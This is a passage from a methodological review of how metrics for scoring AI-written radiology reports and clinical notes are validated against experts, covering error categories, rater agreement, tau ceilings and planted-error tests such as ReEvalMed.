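A missing category can also change the total. Suppose the reference has six findings, including a 3 cm mass, and the candidate's only mistake is to describe the mass as 8 cm. ReXVal has no category for size, so one annotator might count no errors, a second might count one wrong severity, and a third might count a missing 3 cm mass and an invented 8 cm mass. If we apply GREEN's formula to these counts and treat the mass as matched only for the first annotator, the scores are 6/6, 5/6 and 5/7, or 1.00, 0.83 and 0.71.

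DocLens counts a wrong size against both completeness and conciseness. If the reference and the candidate each contain ten claims and differ only in the size, both scores are 0.9. If the candidate leaves out the size instead, it has nine claims, so completeness is still 0.9 but conciseness is 1. The scores can therefore distinguish a changed fact from a missing one in this simple case, but both would also be 0.9 if the candidate had the right size and the wrong lung.

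### Criteria written for each case

A fixed list applies the same aspects to every text. Experts can instead write separate criteria for each case, such as "gives the size of the mass as 3 cm". HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, uses such criteria to score answers to health questions. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar Chinese benchmark, reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Criteria can add or subtract points, and points earned on one can make up for points lost on another.

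Each case has its own criteria, so scores on individual criteria are hard to compare between cases. HealthBench therefore also groups its criteria under five fixed headings: accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and following instructions (The Decoder, *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*). A developer can get separate scores only for groups that somebody has labeled. According to *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), HealthBench's tags don't identify medical topics, so clinicians had to pick out 610 conversations relevant to mental health for that study.

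HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor, covers questions from clinicians. Its makers reduced 15,079 conversations to 525 cases, according to *MDIA* (2026), and *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that its scoring adjusts for answer length. OpenAI developed the newest benchmark in the series, MentalHealthBench (September 2026), with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) criticizes earlier tests of AI in mental health for concentrating on emergencies and measuring success by "broad, predefined criteria".

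Some evidence favors specific criteria. Farrow and colleagues scored each original answer and a copy with one planted error, then measured how often the original scored higher, counting a tie as half. Criteria specific to the question gave 0.61 and generic criteria gave 0.54, where chance would give 0.5. Both figures are poor, and the most common outcome on every benchmark was a tie.

A specific criterion helps only if it mentions the fact that is wrong. Wrong doses and thresholds were among the errors that rubrics caught least often, although reviewers agreed that these errors could change care. A physician writing criteria can't anticipate every number an answer might get wrong. HealthBench Professional did worst, close to chance, probably in part because it averages only 2.16 criteria per question, compared with 11.45 for HealthBench.

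Farrow and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, adding their 13 error types as fixed criteria. With these criteria, the judge caught 91% of fabricated evidence and 62% of treatment errors on part of HealthBench, but it had been given the exact error types to look for. It also often flagged real studies as fabricated, especially recent ones.

Writing criteria for each case takes a lot of expert time. OpenAI's physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses, and OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company turns their feedback into rubrics. Developers of radiology systems usually need less expert time, because each reference report already lists the facts that matter for that patient. They can check each of those facts against the candidate report, look for additions, and classify the mismatches using a fixed list. Visit notes often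 have no reference, so scoring them depends more on a fixed list.

### Aspects from clinicians' complaints

Expert panels may miss problems that bother the people who use the text. Gupta and colleagues at Suki, which sells software for writing visit notes, started from users' complaints instead. They collected a year of feedback on 10,801 notes, including 3,496 written comments, and grouped the comments into themes. They excluded complaints about the software itself and set aside those that a judge couldn't assess from the visit and the note, such as wrong billing codes.

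Many of the remaining complaints combined several questions. Of the 480 users who left an unfavorable comment, 14.3% made such a complaint, most often that something was in the wrong section. An earlier method for turning feedback into checklists would have discarded these complaints because a model judge couldn't reliably assess them with a yes or no. Gupta and colleagues instead split them into separate questions. For misplaced text, they ask about one pair of sections at a time, for example whether a sentence in the patient's history contains a plan or a definite diagnosis. They check separately whether the fact is missing from the correct section.

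The narrower questions made the judge more selective. When Gupta and colleagues asked one broad question, whether content was in the wrong section, the judge found all 126 sentences they had planted but also flagged 28 of 40 unaltered notes (70%). With the narrow questions, it found 109 of the planted sentences and flagged between 2% and 26% of the unaltered notes on each question. Much of the improvement came from more detailed instructions. When the instructions were equally detailed, the broad question was better for detecting whether a note had any misplaced text, and the narrow ones were better for identifying which kind.

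The resulting list includes problems that PDSQI-9 doesn't cover, such as misplaced sentences and "history of" written before a disease the patient still has. It's unclear how complete the list is, though, because a keyword search couldn't classify the complaints of 64.5% of the dissatisfied users.

Gupta and colleagues then checked whether the judges' results matched what clinicians thought of 1,446 notes. The judges saw neither the clinicians' ratings nor their comments. The error rate, averaged over six kinds of error, fell at each step from a rating of 1 to a rating of 5, but its correlation with the rating was only −0.15. For notes with a comment naming a specific problem, the correlation between the rating and the judge's result for that problem was +0.01.

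The judges found most kinds of error little or no more often in notes where clinicians had complained about them than in other notes. In notes with complaints about omissions, the judge found 27% of the facts missing, against 25% in the others. In notes with complaints about unsupported statements, it found 4.5% of sentences unsupported, against 8.5% in the others. Only diagnoses wrongly combined under one heading were markedly more common in notes with complaints about them, at 2.4% against 1.5%.

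The judges also agreed poorly with clinicians who had marked misplaced sentences in ACI-Bench. Only 24% of the judges' flags were correct, and they found 13% of the 46 marked sentences. The clinicians wanted 32 of the 46 moved from the plan to the assessment. Splitting the complaint into four section pairs left out this move, the most common one, because the judges treat assessment and plan as one section.

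Omissions may have a different explanation. Even notes rated 5 lacked about 21% of the facts, so clinicians evidently don't mind most omissions. A doctor who complains may be thinking of one important missing fact, which would barely change a rate that weights all missing facts equally. The judges already label each error as low, medium or high severity, so a developer could test this by repeating the comparison with complaints using only high-severity omissions.

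## Comparing a metric with experts' error counts

Once a developer has a list of aspects, the next question is which of them a metric responds to. Most published comparisons with experts use only the total error count. Making the comparison aspect by aspect takes four steps:

1. Collect candidates that real systems wrote, preferably several for each patient.
2. Have at least two experts read each candidate independently and log every error with its aspect, its clinical significance, the sentence it is in and the reason for the judgment.
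3. Measure how well the experts agree with each other on each aspect.
4. Correlate the metric's scores with the experts' count for each aspect.

The last step can reveal a weakness that the total error count hides. Xu and colleagues released RadEvalExpert, a dataset of 208 references, each with three candidates written by MAIRA-2 and two other models. Radiologists sorted the errors into ReXVal's six categories plus one for unclear writing, and marked each error as significant or insignificant. With the sign flipped so that higher is better, GREEN's tau was 0.25 for significant omissions but only 0.08 for significant false findings, with a 95% confidence interval that includes 0. A CheXbert score had a much higher tau for significant omissions, 0.50, but its tau for all significant errors combined was slightly negative. A developer who looked only at the total would have rejected one of the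 best available metrics for detecting omissions. For wrong location and wrong severity, even the top three metrics had intervals that include 0.

For each metric, the analysis left out the patients whose three candidates all got the same score. The metrics were therefore evaluated on slightly different sets of reports, so their results aren't quite comparable.

### Expert agreement as a reference level

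A metric's correlation of 0.35 with a radiologist's error counts is poor if a second radiologist reaches 0.69 but respectable if the second reaches only 0.40, so the third step comes before the fourth.

However, a metric can agree with radiologists better than they agree with one another, so expert agreement isn't a strict ceiling. Suppose two radiologists' counts each equal the true count plus random error, and the errors are independent and equally large. If the two sets of counts have a Pearson correlation of $r$, a metric that always returned the true count would have a correlation of $\sqrt{r}$ with either set. With $r = 0.49$, that is 0.70. The same reasoning holds loosely for Kendall's tau. RadMatch exceeded the agreement between radiologists in one test (0.45 against 0.40), and a metric that does so can still have room to improve.

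The reference level also depends on how researchers compute it. Ostmeier and colleagues give a range of 0.48 to 0.64 for ReXVal, which puts GREEN's 0.63 near the top. Corbière and colleagues cite the same work but use 0.81, well above GREEN's score. The two figures may come from different calculations, for example if one compares single radiologists and the other compares averages.

### Disagreement in ReXVal

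ReXVal has four candidate reports for each of 50 reference reports from MIMIC-CXR. In ReEvalMed, Li and colleagues calculated the correlation between the error counts of each pair of the six radiologists, separately for each error category and each of the four sets of candidates. They averaged the correlations over all pairs in each set. For each category, the table gives the lowest and highest of the four averages.

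| Category | Significant errors | Insignificant errors |
|---|---|---|
| False finding | 0.32 to 0.55 | 0.16 to 0.24 |
| Missing finding | 0.41 to 0.45 | 0.21 to 0.30 |
| Wrong location | 0.23 to 0.42 | −0.03 to 0.32 |
| Wrong severity | 0.24 to 0.40 | −0.03 to 0.31 |
| Added comparison | 0.12 to 0.43 | −0.06 to 0.00 |
| Missing comparison | 0.12 to 0.41 | −0.03 to 0.27 |

Li and colleagues conclude that a high correlation with ReXVal's counts can't establish that a metric is clinically reliable. That seems right for some rows and too pessimistic for others, because researchers usually compare metrics with the six radiologists' combined counts, and an average is steadier than any one person. If pairs of raters correlate at $r$, the standard estimate for the reliability of the average of $k$ raters is

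$$\frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

Averaging six raters' counts gives a reliability of 0.80 when $r = 0.40$, which is good enough to test a metric on significant false or missing findings. When $r = 0.12$, the reliability is only 0.45. For insignificant added comparisons, $r$ is about 0 or below, so averaging doesn't help and a metric's correlation with that count is meaningless.

ReXVal also can't show what the radiologists disagreed about, because it records counts without reasons. If one radiologist counts one significant error and another counts none, the second may have overlooked the error or judged it harmless. Two radiologists who each report one error may also disagree, since they may mean different sentences. A log with the sentence and the reason would settle both cases.

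The candidates are a further problem because they are real reports about other patients, not the output of a report generator. For each reference, BLEU, BERTScore, a RadGraph score and a CheXbert similarity were each used to retrieve a well-matching report from MIMIC-CXR's training data. The report that BLEU scores highest out of thousands is quite likely to be one that it overrates. ReXVal therefore contains an unusual number of the metrics' scoring errors and few of the errors that generators make.

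Results on ReXVal have not carried over well to RadEvalExpert. According to the review *Faithful AI in Medicine*, the study behind ReXVal found BERTScore and RadGraph F1 more reliable than BLEU and CheXbert F1. RadGraph F1 has a tau of 0.57 with the total number of errors in ReXVal, and BERTScore has 0.49. On RadEvalExpert, Huang and colleagues measured 0.014 for RadGraph F1 and 0.034 for BERTScore. RadEvalExpert also draws on more hospitals and longer sections of the report, so ReXVal's retrieved candidates may not be the main cause of the difference.

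### Agreeing that an error exists, but not that it matters

MetricEval-BodyCT, which Corbière and colleagues released in 2026, comes closer to the log described above. It covers 100 CT scans of the chest or abdomen. For each scan, a language model rewrote the reference report three times and inserted between 0 and 7 errors in each version, for a total of 300 candidates. Two radiologists from a group of four read each candidate without knowing which errors it contained. They logged the category, significance and line of every error they found.

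The radiologists logged 1,582 errors across the 600 readings, and an error counts twice if both readers found it. More than half (57%) were false findings, 14% were errors of certainty and 9% were omissions. The researchers intended every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists rated only 29% of the logged errors that way. They judged 71% of the false findings insignificant, often because the added finding was benign. They weren't inventing errors, since they logged only three in 32 readings of candidates with nothing planted.

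The two readers' total counts had a tau of 0.69, but their counts of significant errors had a tau of 0.40. So the radiologists mostly noticed the same errors but disagreed about which ones would change the patient's care. *RadCLARE*, which tests software for finding errors in finished hospital reports, also suggests that finding and classifying errors is easier than judging their significance. Two radiologists annotated 1,000 reports, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 for detecting errors. For errors that both had found, their agreement on the type was 0.94 on a similar scale.

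A developer should therefore expect a lower correlation with significant errors than with all errors, even from a good metric. Having the experts practise on shared examples first also helps.

MetricEval-BodyCT has its own weakness because its candidates are edited copies of the reference. They convey 90% of the critical and urgent findings by RadMatch's count, while RadEvalExpert's candidates, which real models wrote, convey 20%. A metric that correctly ranks reports with few errors may do worse on reports that are mostly wrong.

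The instructions can change the counts even more than the choice of reader. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial AI scribes, programs that write visit notes. They gave the same model reviewer the same 1,295 suspected errors under two sets of instructions. The reviewer confirmed 9.3% when told to reject every suspected error it defensibly could, and 79.0% under lenient instructions. Clinicians may be less easily swayed, but the result is a good reason to write down what counts as an error before anyone starts reading, and to publish that standard with the counts.

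### Ratings of notes

Evaluators of visit notes often ask for ratings instead of logging errors. PDQI-9, the form PDSQI-9 is based on, has nine items scored from 1 to 5, for a total between 9 and 45. Walker, Wang and colleagues had planned to use it to compare emergency department notes written with and without a human scribe (*The 9-Item Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9) score is not useful*, 2017). Two experienced clinicians rated each of 217 notes, and the correlation between their totals was 0.07. One note got 18 from one rater and 41 from the other.

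Walker and colleagues then had all nine raters score four notes chosen as examples of good and poor quality, but the scores didn't distinguish the notes. Some raters were stricter than others. Yet each rater's nine item scores tended to rise and fall together (Cronbach's alpha, which measures this, was 0.93). Alpha can therefore be high even when there is almost no agreement between raters.

The raters had no training, spent two to four minutes per note and saw only the one visit. The scale's developers had found good agreement, but their raters took 7 to 10 minutes per chart and could see the patient's whole history. The study is therefore strong evidence that untrained raters shouldn't use the form, but weaker evidence that the form itself is flawed.

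Agreement was also low on a simpler question. When asked whether a note had any errors or omissions, the two raters gave the same answer for 55% of notes. They would agree on 51% by chance if each answered yes for about 43% of notes, which is roughly the rate of omissions the study reports. This is one reason to ask experts to log specific errors, since a yes-or-no question leaves each rater to decide how serious a problem must be to count.

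Later evaluations of AI-written notes can look better than this because they report different statistics. In *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation*, two groups of evaluators scored 55 notes on a modified PDQI-9. Their scores were within one point of each other at least 96% of the time on every item, but the intraclass correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.35. This can happen when nearly all the scores are high. If two raters each give a random 90% of notes a 5 and the rest a 4, they match exactly 82% of the time and are never more than a point apart, although their scores are unrelated. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* reports a similar pattern, with exact matches in 62% of paired ratings but an average weighted kappa of only 0.19.

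Ratings like these might still show that most notes are acceptable, but they can't validate a metric, because if the raters don't agree on which notes are worse, there is no consistent ranking for the metric's scores to correlate with.

### Why rare aspects give unstable results

Splitting the counts by aspect leaves most reports with a count of zero, and this affects tau-b in a way that is easy to overlook. Let $C$ and $D$ be the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, $N$ the number of all pairs, $T_m$ the pairs with equal metric scores and $T_e$ the pairs with equal expert counts. Then

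$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(N - T_m)(N - T_e)}}$$

Suppose that 2 reports out of 100 contain a wrong comparison with an earlier scan. There are 4,950 pairs, but only 2 × 98 = 196 of them have different expert counts. A metric without tied scores that ranks both faulty reports below all the others gets

$$\frac{196}{\sqrt{4950 \times 196}} \approx 0.20$$

So the best possible tau-b here is 0.20. If one of the two faulty reports moves to the middle of the ranking, tau-b falls by half, to 0.10.

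Two experts who each mark one error in the same two reports and none in the rest get a tau-b of 1, because their counts are tied in the same places. A metric that gives every report a different score can't reach 1 when the experts' counts have ties. For rare aspects, where most counts are tied, this makes the gap between experts and a metric look larger than it is. In MetricEval-BodyCT, the radiologists' tau for measurement errors was 0.82, and the best metric, RadFact, reached 0.17. But the number of measurement errors differed between candidates for only 18 of the 100 scans. If 18 of the 300 candidates had one such error each and the rest had none, a metric without ties couldn't exceed 0.34.

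For a rare aspect, it's clearer to report how often the metric scores a faulty report below a faultless one. In the example with two faulty reports, this figure is 100% before the change and 75% after it. It has no artificial ceiling, but it still rests on two reports. Comparison errors in MetricEval-BodyCT differed between candidates for only 8 scans, and the interval for the radiologists' agreement ran from −0.02 to 0.69, so the data would fit almost any conclusion about a metric.

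Collecting more reports helps, but examples of rare errors accumulate slowly. If 2% of reports contain a certain error, finding 30 examples takes about 1,500 reports, each read by two experts. A developer can instead choose reports where the error is more likely, such as reports on patients who had an earlier scan, or merge related aspects. If neither is enough, the developer needs to plant errors in reports to test the metric on that aspect.

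### Longer reports have more errors

A report with 20 findings has more chances to be wrong than one with 4. A metric can therefore correlate with error counts just by tracking report length, without detecting any errors.

Huang and colleagues tested how well report length alone tracks experts' error counts. Their baseline was the number of findings in both reports. They compared it with their own evaluator, which uses Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers. For each finding in one report, Jev estimates the probability that the other report supports it, contradicts it or doesn't address it, and the evaluator adds up the probabilities of a discrepancy. They ran the comparison on RadEvalExpert and on RadEvalX, where two radiologists agreed on error counts for 100 reports from a single model.

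| Method | RadEvalExpert, all errors | RadEvalExpert, significant | RadEvalX, all errors | RadEvalX, significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding count | 0.261 | 0.209 | 0.288 | 0.123 |
| GREEN | 0.180 | 0.193 | 0.448 | 0.347 |
| Jev, one question per finding | 0.398 | 0.352 | 0.573 | 0.346 |

On RadEvalExpert, a count of findings agreed with the radiologists' error totals better than GREEN did, even though the count doesn't measure whether anything is correct. The intervals overlap, so the count may not be better. On RadEvalX, GREEN was clearly more useful than the count, especially for significant errors.

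GREEN may do poorly on RadEvalExpert partly because it is a proportion. For example, a long candidate report with 18 matched findings and 2 significant errors would score 18/20, or 0.90, while a short one with 3 matched findings and 1 significant error would score 3/4, or 0.75. GREEN therefore ranks the long report higher, but ranking by error count puts it lower. Both rankings are valid, because GREEN reflects the rate of errors rather than their number.

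Huang and colleagues' results support this explanation. They used the same Jev judgments to calculate both a sum of discrepancies and an F1 score, which adjusts for length. On 200 candidates from RadEvalExpert, the sum had a tau of 0.320 with total errors, while the F1 had a tau of only 0.111. This difference came entirely from how the scores were calculated. On RadEvalX, the taus were close, at 0.582 for the sum and 0.561 for the F1.

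It makes sense to compare metrics that are proportions with errors per finding, and metrics that are sums with error counts, and to report the number of findings as a baseline next to every metric. The same check works for a single aspect. For errors in the size of a finding, the baseline could be the number of measurements in the two reports.

### Ranking candidates for the same examination

A stronger remedy is to compare only candidates that describe the same examination. RadEvalExpert's 624 candidates form 194,376 pairs, but only 624 of those (0.3%) are pairs from the same examination. An ordinary tau on this dataset therefore mostly measures how well the metric ranks different patients' reports by number of errors, and sicker patients usually have more to report. But someone choosing between two systems wants to know which one wrote the better report about a given patient.

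Huang and colleagues compute

$$W = \frac{\text{concordant} - \text{discordant}}{\text{all pairs of candidates for the same examination}}$$

Suppose radiologists count 1, 2 and 4 errors in three candidates for one scan, and a metric scores them 0.7, 0.8 and 0.5. The metric reverses the first two and orders the other two pairs correctly, so $W$ is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Tied pairs count in the denominator but not the numerator, so if the radiologists had counted 1, 2 and 2 errors, a perfect metric would get only 0.67. $W$ therefore isn't directly comparable with tau-b.

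On RadEvalExpert, Jev's $W$ was 0.205 and the finding count's was 0.101. This baseline doesn't drop to 0 because the three candidates share a reference but can still differ in length. Restricting the comparison can also change the apparent size of one metric's advantage. In Corbière and colleagues' analysis of significant errors, RadMatch's lead over CRIMSON shrank from 0.27 to 0.10.

The ordinary tau remains the right measure for some uses, such as deciding which patients' drafts a radiologist should check first. But a developer choosing between systems needs several candidates per patient. RadEvalX has only one per reference, so nobody can compute $W$ on it. Sampling candidates at random can also leave too few pairs. The random subset of 200 candidates that Huang and colleagues used for their slower comparisons came from 138 examinations and contained only 69 usable pairs, too few to distinguish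 Jev from RadMatch. Scoring all three candidates from 66 examinations, 198 reports in total, would have given 198 pairs.

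## Testing a metric with one planted error at a time

To test a metric with a planted error, a researcher makes two copies of a correct report and changes the same aspect in each, harmfully in one and harmlessly in the other. Suppose the report contains the sentence "The heart is mildly enlarged." Changing "mildly" to "severely" could affect the patient's treatment, while changing it to "slightly" should make no difference. A metric that handles severity well scores the "severely" version clearly lower than the original and the "slightly" version almost the same as the original.

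BLEU and ROUGE-L can't pass this test. Each edit replaces a matching word with a non-matching one in the same place, so both versions get the same score.

The test needs both harmless and harmful edits. A metric that gave every report 0.5 would pass a test that used only harmless edits, and one that gave 0 to anything except an exact copy of the reference would pass a test that used only harmful ones.

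### Earlier tests on general text

The method comes from research on translations, summaries and other general text. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (Sai, Dixit and colleagues, 2021) introduced the 34 kinds of alteration that Gehrmann and colleagues mention in their survey. Most make a text worse on a single criterion, for example by changing a name or dropping a phrase. A few are harmless, such as writing "two hours" for "2 hours".

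Fifteen annotators rated how much each kind of alteration changed a text. Sai and colleagues then compared the fall in the human rating $h$ with the fall in the metric's score $f$, both on a scale from 0 to 1. With $p$ for the original text and $\hat{p}$ for the altered one, the deviation is

$$s = \big(h(\hat{p}) - h(p)\big) - \big(f(\hat{p}) - f(p)\big)$$

If the human rating and the metric's score both start at 1, and the rating falls to 0.4 but the score falls only to 0.95, $s$ is −0.6 + 0.05 = −0.55, so the metric reacts too weakly. A positive value means it reacts too strongly. One rating for each kind of alteration would be too coarse in medicine, because a wrong measurement can be dangerous for a tumour but trivial for a breathing tube.

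*On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler rule that needs no human ratings. The researchers took texts written by people, damaged them, and scored both versions against texts that other people had written from the same source. A metric fails if the damaged texts don't score lower on average. They also increased the damage in steps and required the score to fall at each step.

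The metrics passed most of these tests, but several failed when He and colleagues cut off the ends of summaries. BERTScore's F1 didn't fall steadily as the summaries got shorter, because its precision rose while its recall fell. He and colleagues suspect that different people's summaries of an article resemble each other most at the beginning, so cutting the end removes the words least likely to match. If a radiology report stopped before its last finding, a developer would likewise notice only by looking at recall separately.

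All the metrics passed the same test on single-sentence translations, where the two human versions differed by only a few words. That closeness matters for medical tests, which usually plant the error in a copy of the reference. An unaltered copy gets a perfect score, so almost any edit lowers the score. Real candidates are never that close to the reference, and a metric that penalizes an error in a near-copy may miss it in an ordinary candidate.

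Passing these tests doesn't make a metric good, since BLEU passed every translation test even though newer metrics agree better with human ratings. He et al. also note that their list of tests is incomplete. When they had a program search for edits that BERTScore misses, it found that changing "seven" to "eight" in one sentence raised the score by 0.28%. The pattern didn't hold across the whole dataset, but any medical version of the test should include wrong numbers.

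### ReEvalMed's 400 pairs

In ReEvalMed, Li and colleagues applied the method to chest X-ray reports. They took 50 random reports from MIMIC-CXR and 20 detailed ones from ReXVal. The language model DeepSeek-R1 rewrote them, changing one of the twelve aspects each time, and clinicians checked every pair of original and rewritten text. Unlike ReXVal, the dataset includes an explanation for each pair of why the change does or doesn't matter.

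Location, severity, description and comparison each have ten harmful and ten harmless pairs for every type of error (omission, fabrication and inaccuracy). The other eight aspects each have ten harmful and ten harmless pairs, with the error types mixed. That makes 4 × 3 + 8 = 20 groups, with 200 harmful and 200 harmless pairs in total.

Li and colleagues ran nine metrics on these pairs and multiplied the scores by 100. They call a metric's average on the harmful pairs its "Discriminative Score", and lower is better. This is different from discrimination, the share of significant errors a metric flags, where higher is better. The average on the harmless pairs is the "Robustness Score", and higher is better. The table includes two metrics not yet described: AlignScore, which estimates whether one text supports another, and RaTEScore, which compares medical terms.

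| Metric | Harmful pairs (Discriminative Score) | Harmless pairs (Robustness Score) | Harmless minus harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXbert F1 | 87.7 | 90.4 | +2.7 |
| GREEN | 74.3 | 74.8 | +0.5 |
| BERTScore | 97.3 | 93.0 | −4.3 |
| AlignScore | 71.5 | 63.1 | −8.4 |
| RaTEScore | 89.2 | 76.4 | −12.8 |
| METEOR | 89.4 | 70.2 | −19.2 |
| ROUGE-L | 87.9 | 66.0 | −22.0 |
| RadGraph F1 | 81.4 | 58.6 | −22.8 |
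| BLEU | 78.5 | 41.9 | −36.6 |

A good metric would have a large positive difference. Seven of the nine have a negative one, meaning they scored dangerous errors higher than harmless rewording. Li and colleagues conclude that none of the metrics handles both well. But much of the reversal comes from how the researchers built the pairs, so the results for single aspects are more informative than these totals.

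### Blind spots that follow from what a metric extracts

CheXbert shows the clearest pattern.

| Change | Harmful pairs | Harmless pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 60.3 | 89.7 |
| Negation | 69.2 | 83.8 |
| Terminology | 69.4 | 80.0 |
| Size and distance | 94.4 | 95.0 |
| Wrong severity | 95.4 | 94.6 |
| Wrong comparison | 96.7 | 94.9 |
| Wrong location | 99.9 | 95.4 |

These results follow from CheXbert's labels. Reversing a negation changes a label, and so does turning "may represent pneumonia" into "pneumonia", so the score falls in both cases. Moving a rib fracture from left to right changes no label because the labels don't record the side, so the score stays almost perfect.

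The same reasoning applies to any metric that extracts facts from both texts and then compares only those facts. Write $e(x)$ for what the metric extracts from a text $x$, and $g$ for the comparison. The score of a candidate $x$ against a reference $y$ is $g(e(x), e(y))$. If an error turns $x$ into $x'$ without changing what the metric extracts, then

$$e(x') = e(x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad g(e(x'), e(y)) = g(e(x), e(y))$$

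and the score can't change at all. CheXbert's 99.9 for wrong locations is presumably short of 100 because the labeler itself sometimes reads a reworded sentence differently. A developer can therefore predict many blind spots without running a test, by listing what the metric extracts and looking for aspects that aren't on the list. The test is still useful for confirming the prediction and for finding extraction mistakes.

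RadGraph F1's graph covers both location and negation, but the metric still gave harmful pairs 90.5 for location errors and 89.2 for negation errors. If a report has 20 entities and an error changes one of them, the other 19 still match, and the entity score is 0.95. The error lowers the score, but the correct findings keep it high. Giving dangerous errors more weight would help RadGraph F1, but CheXbert would need new labels first.

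BERTScore seems to have a similar weakness. Among harmful pairs, it gave the highest scores to those with the wrong location (99.5), severity (99.2) or size (99.1), errors that often change only one word. It scored harmful changes of style lowest, at 93.5, probably because those rewrites changed the most words. The labels can also be misleading, since one of Li and colleagues' harmful "style" examples changes "left greater than right" to "more on the right", which is an error of location.

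### Why the harmful pairs scored higher

Li and colleagues kept much of the surrounding report in the harmful pairs, so that the error would be the main difference between the two texts. In the harmless pairs they often kept only the changed part, so that identical text elsewhere in the report wouldn't produce a high score. Each choice is reasonable for its own half of the test, but together they usually give a harmful pair more matching text than a harmless one, which raises the harmful pair's score on any metric that measures similarity.

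The effect on BLEU is easy to calculate. Suppose one word in the middle of a 40-word report changes, and no run of words repeats. The altered report keeps 39 of 40 single words, 37 of 39 two-word runs, 35 of 38 three-word runs and 33 of 37 four-word runs, so

$$\text{BLEU} = \left(\tfrac{39}{40}\cdot\tfrac{37}{39}\cdot\tfrac{35}{38}\cdot\tfrac{33}{37}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.93$$

If the fourth word of an isolated eight-word sentence changes instead, the result is

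$$\text{BLEU} = \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\cdot\tfrac{5}{7}\cdot\tfrac{3}{6}\cdot\tfrac{1}{5}\right)^{1/4} = 0.50$$

The edit is one word in both cases, and the difference of 0.43 comes entirely from the surrounding text. This difference is larger than the gap between BLEU's two averages in ReEvalMed.

Some of the harmless texts must have been very short, because BLEU averaged exactly 0.00 on harmless changes in the wording of severity. Li and colleagues give the example of "Severe cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart) rewritten as "Moderate-to-severe cardiomegaly". A two-word reference contains no four-word run, so standard BLEU is 0 for any candidate. For harmful inaccuracies about severity, BLEU averaged 90.0.

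*Beyond Scalar Scores*, a later analysis of the same 400 pairs, supports this explanation. It turned each metric's scores into yes-or-no verdicts, counting scores below a threshold as significant errors. The chosen threshold maximized the lower of two accuracies, one on harmful pairs and one on harmless pairs. Even with the threshold chosen on the test pairs, BLEU got only 19% of each group right and BERTScore got 24%, while guessing would get 50%. Reversing BLEU's verdicts, so that a high score meant a significant error, would make 81% of them correct. Ignorance of medicine can't explain this, since a metric with no medical knowledge would be right about half the time. BLEU's scores probably reflected how much text the two passages in each pair shared.

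GREEN's two averages are hard to interpret for another reason. If a report has four findings and GREEN catches a significant error in one of them, it matches the other three and returns 3/4, or 0.75. A harmless pair with a single finding scores 0 if GREEN counts the change as a significant error and 1 otherwise, so wrongly penalizing a quarter of such pairs also gives an average of 0.75. Averages of 74.3 and 74.8 could therefore come from a metric that catches every harmful error and wrongly penalizes a quarter of the harmless changes, or from a much worse one.

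Some of the reversal would remain even with equal context. Li and colleagues' harmful example for location changes "left-sided" to "right" in a six-word phrase. Their harmless example rewrites "New left retrocardiac opacity" as "New opacity behind the heart on the left side". Neither example has surrounding text, yet word F1 is 0.83 for the wrong side and 0.46 for the harmless rewrite. The same problem occurs in real reports, where a dangerous error can be a single word and a colleague can describe the same finding in entirely different words. This part of the reversal therefore reflects a weakness in the metric, unlike the part caused by unequal context, which is a flaw in the test.

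This criticism doesn't undermine the finding that CheXbert largely misses wrong locations. Within the harmful pairs, where Li and colleagues kept the context, wrong locations scored 99.9 and reversed negations 69.2. The criticism does undermine the claim that BLEU or BERTScore gives dangerous errors higher scores than harmless ones.

### The severity test and its four reports

Li and colleagues also tested whether scores fall as errors get worse. They took four reports from ReXVal and rewrote each at five levels:

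- Level 0 changes only the style.
- Level 1 has minor errors of fact that don't affect care.
- Level 2 has one clinically significant error.
- Level 3 has several significant errors, typically three.
- Level 4 has a contradiction within the report, such as a catheter that was removed in one sentence and is badly placed in another.

Every metric's average fell from level 0 to level 1 and from level 2 to level 3. But every average rose from level 1 to level 2, where the first significant error appears, and from level 3 to level 4.

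Li and colleagues attribute the first rise to their test design. The minor errors often came with large changes of wording, while the significant error was a small edit in an otherwise unchanged report. The 400 pairs have the same problem, and it makes this part of the test weak evidence about clinical understanding.

The rise at level 4 needn't be a fault. A metric that counts errors should penalize three significant errors more than one contradiction. Clinicians may well find the contradiction more alarming, since it makes them doubt the whole report, but some would weigh the errors differently. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026), which tests metrics on general text damaged to six degrees, notes that finer levels would be hard to define because they could overlap. A safer design for medical reports would add errors one at a time to the same text, so that each version kept all the earlier errors.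 Every version would then be worse than the last, however a clinician weighed the errors.

Four reports are also too few. The nine metrics agreed, but they all scored the same 20 rewrites, so a single oddly written one could have moved all nine averages in the same direction.

### What ten pairs can show

The main test has only ten errors in each group, so its results are rough. If a metric catches 8 of 10 errors, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 44% to 97%. With 80 of 100, it would run from about 71% to 87%. The gap between CheXbert's scores for negation and location is credible because it is large and could be predicted from the labels. A gap of a few points between two aspects is probably due to chance.

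Li and colleagues give intervals only for each metric's overall average, such as 70.9 to 77.7 for GREEN on harmful pairs, and not for single aspects. For GREEN and BERTScore, a calculation from the 20 group averages alone reproduces these intervals, so they reflect how much the groups differ, not how precisely the test measured any one group. Li and colleagues also chose not to run significance tests, because they wanted to expose weaknesses rather than rank the metrics. Nine metrics and 20 groups give 180 results on each side, so some of the most striking ones will be due to chance.

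The 400 pairs also come from only 70 original reports, or nearly six per report on average. If a report is unusually hard for a metric, several of its pairs may fail together, so the 400 pairs carry less information than pairs from 400 separate reports would.

### Planted errors in CT reports

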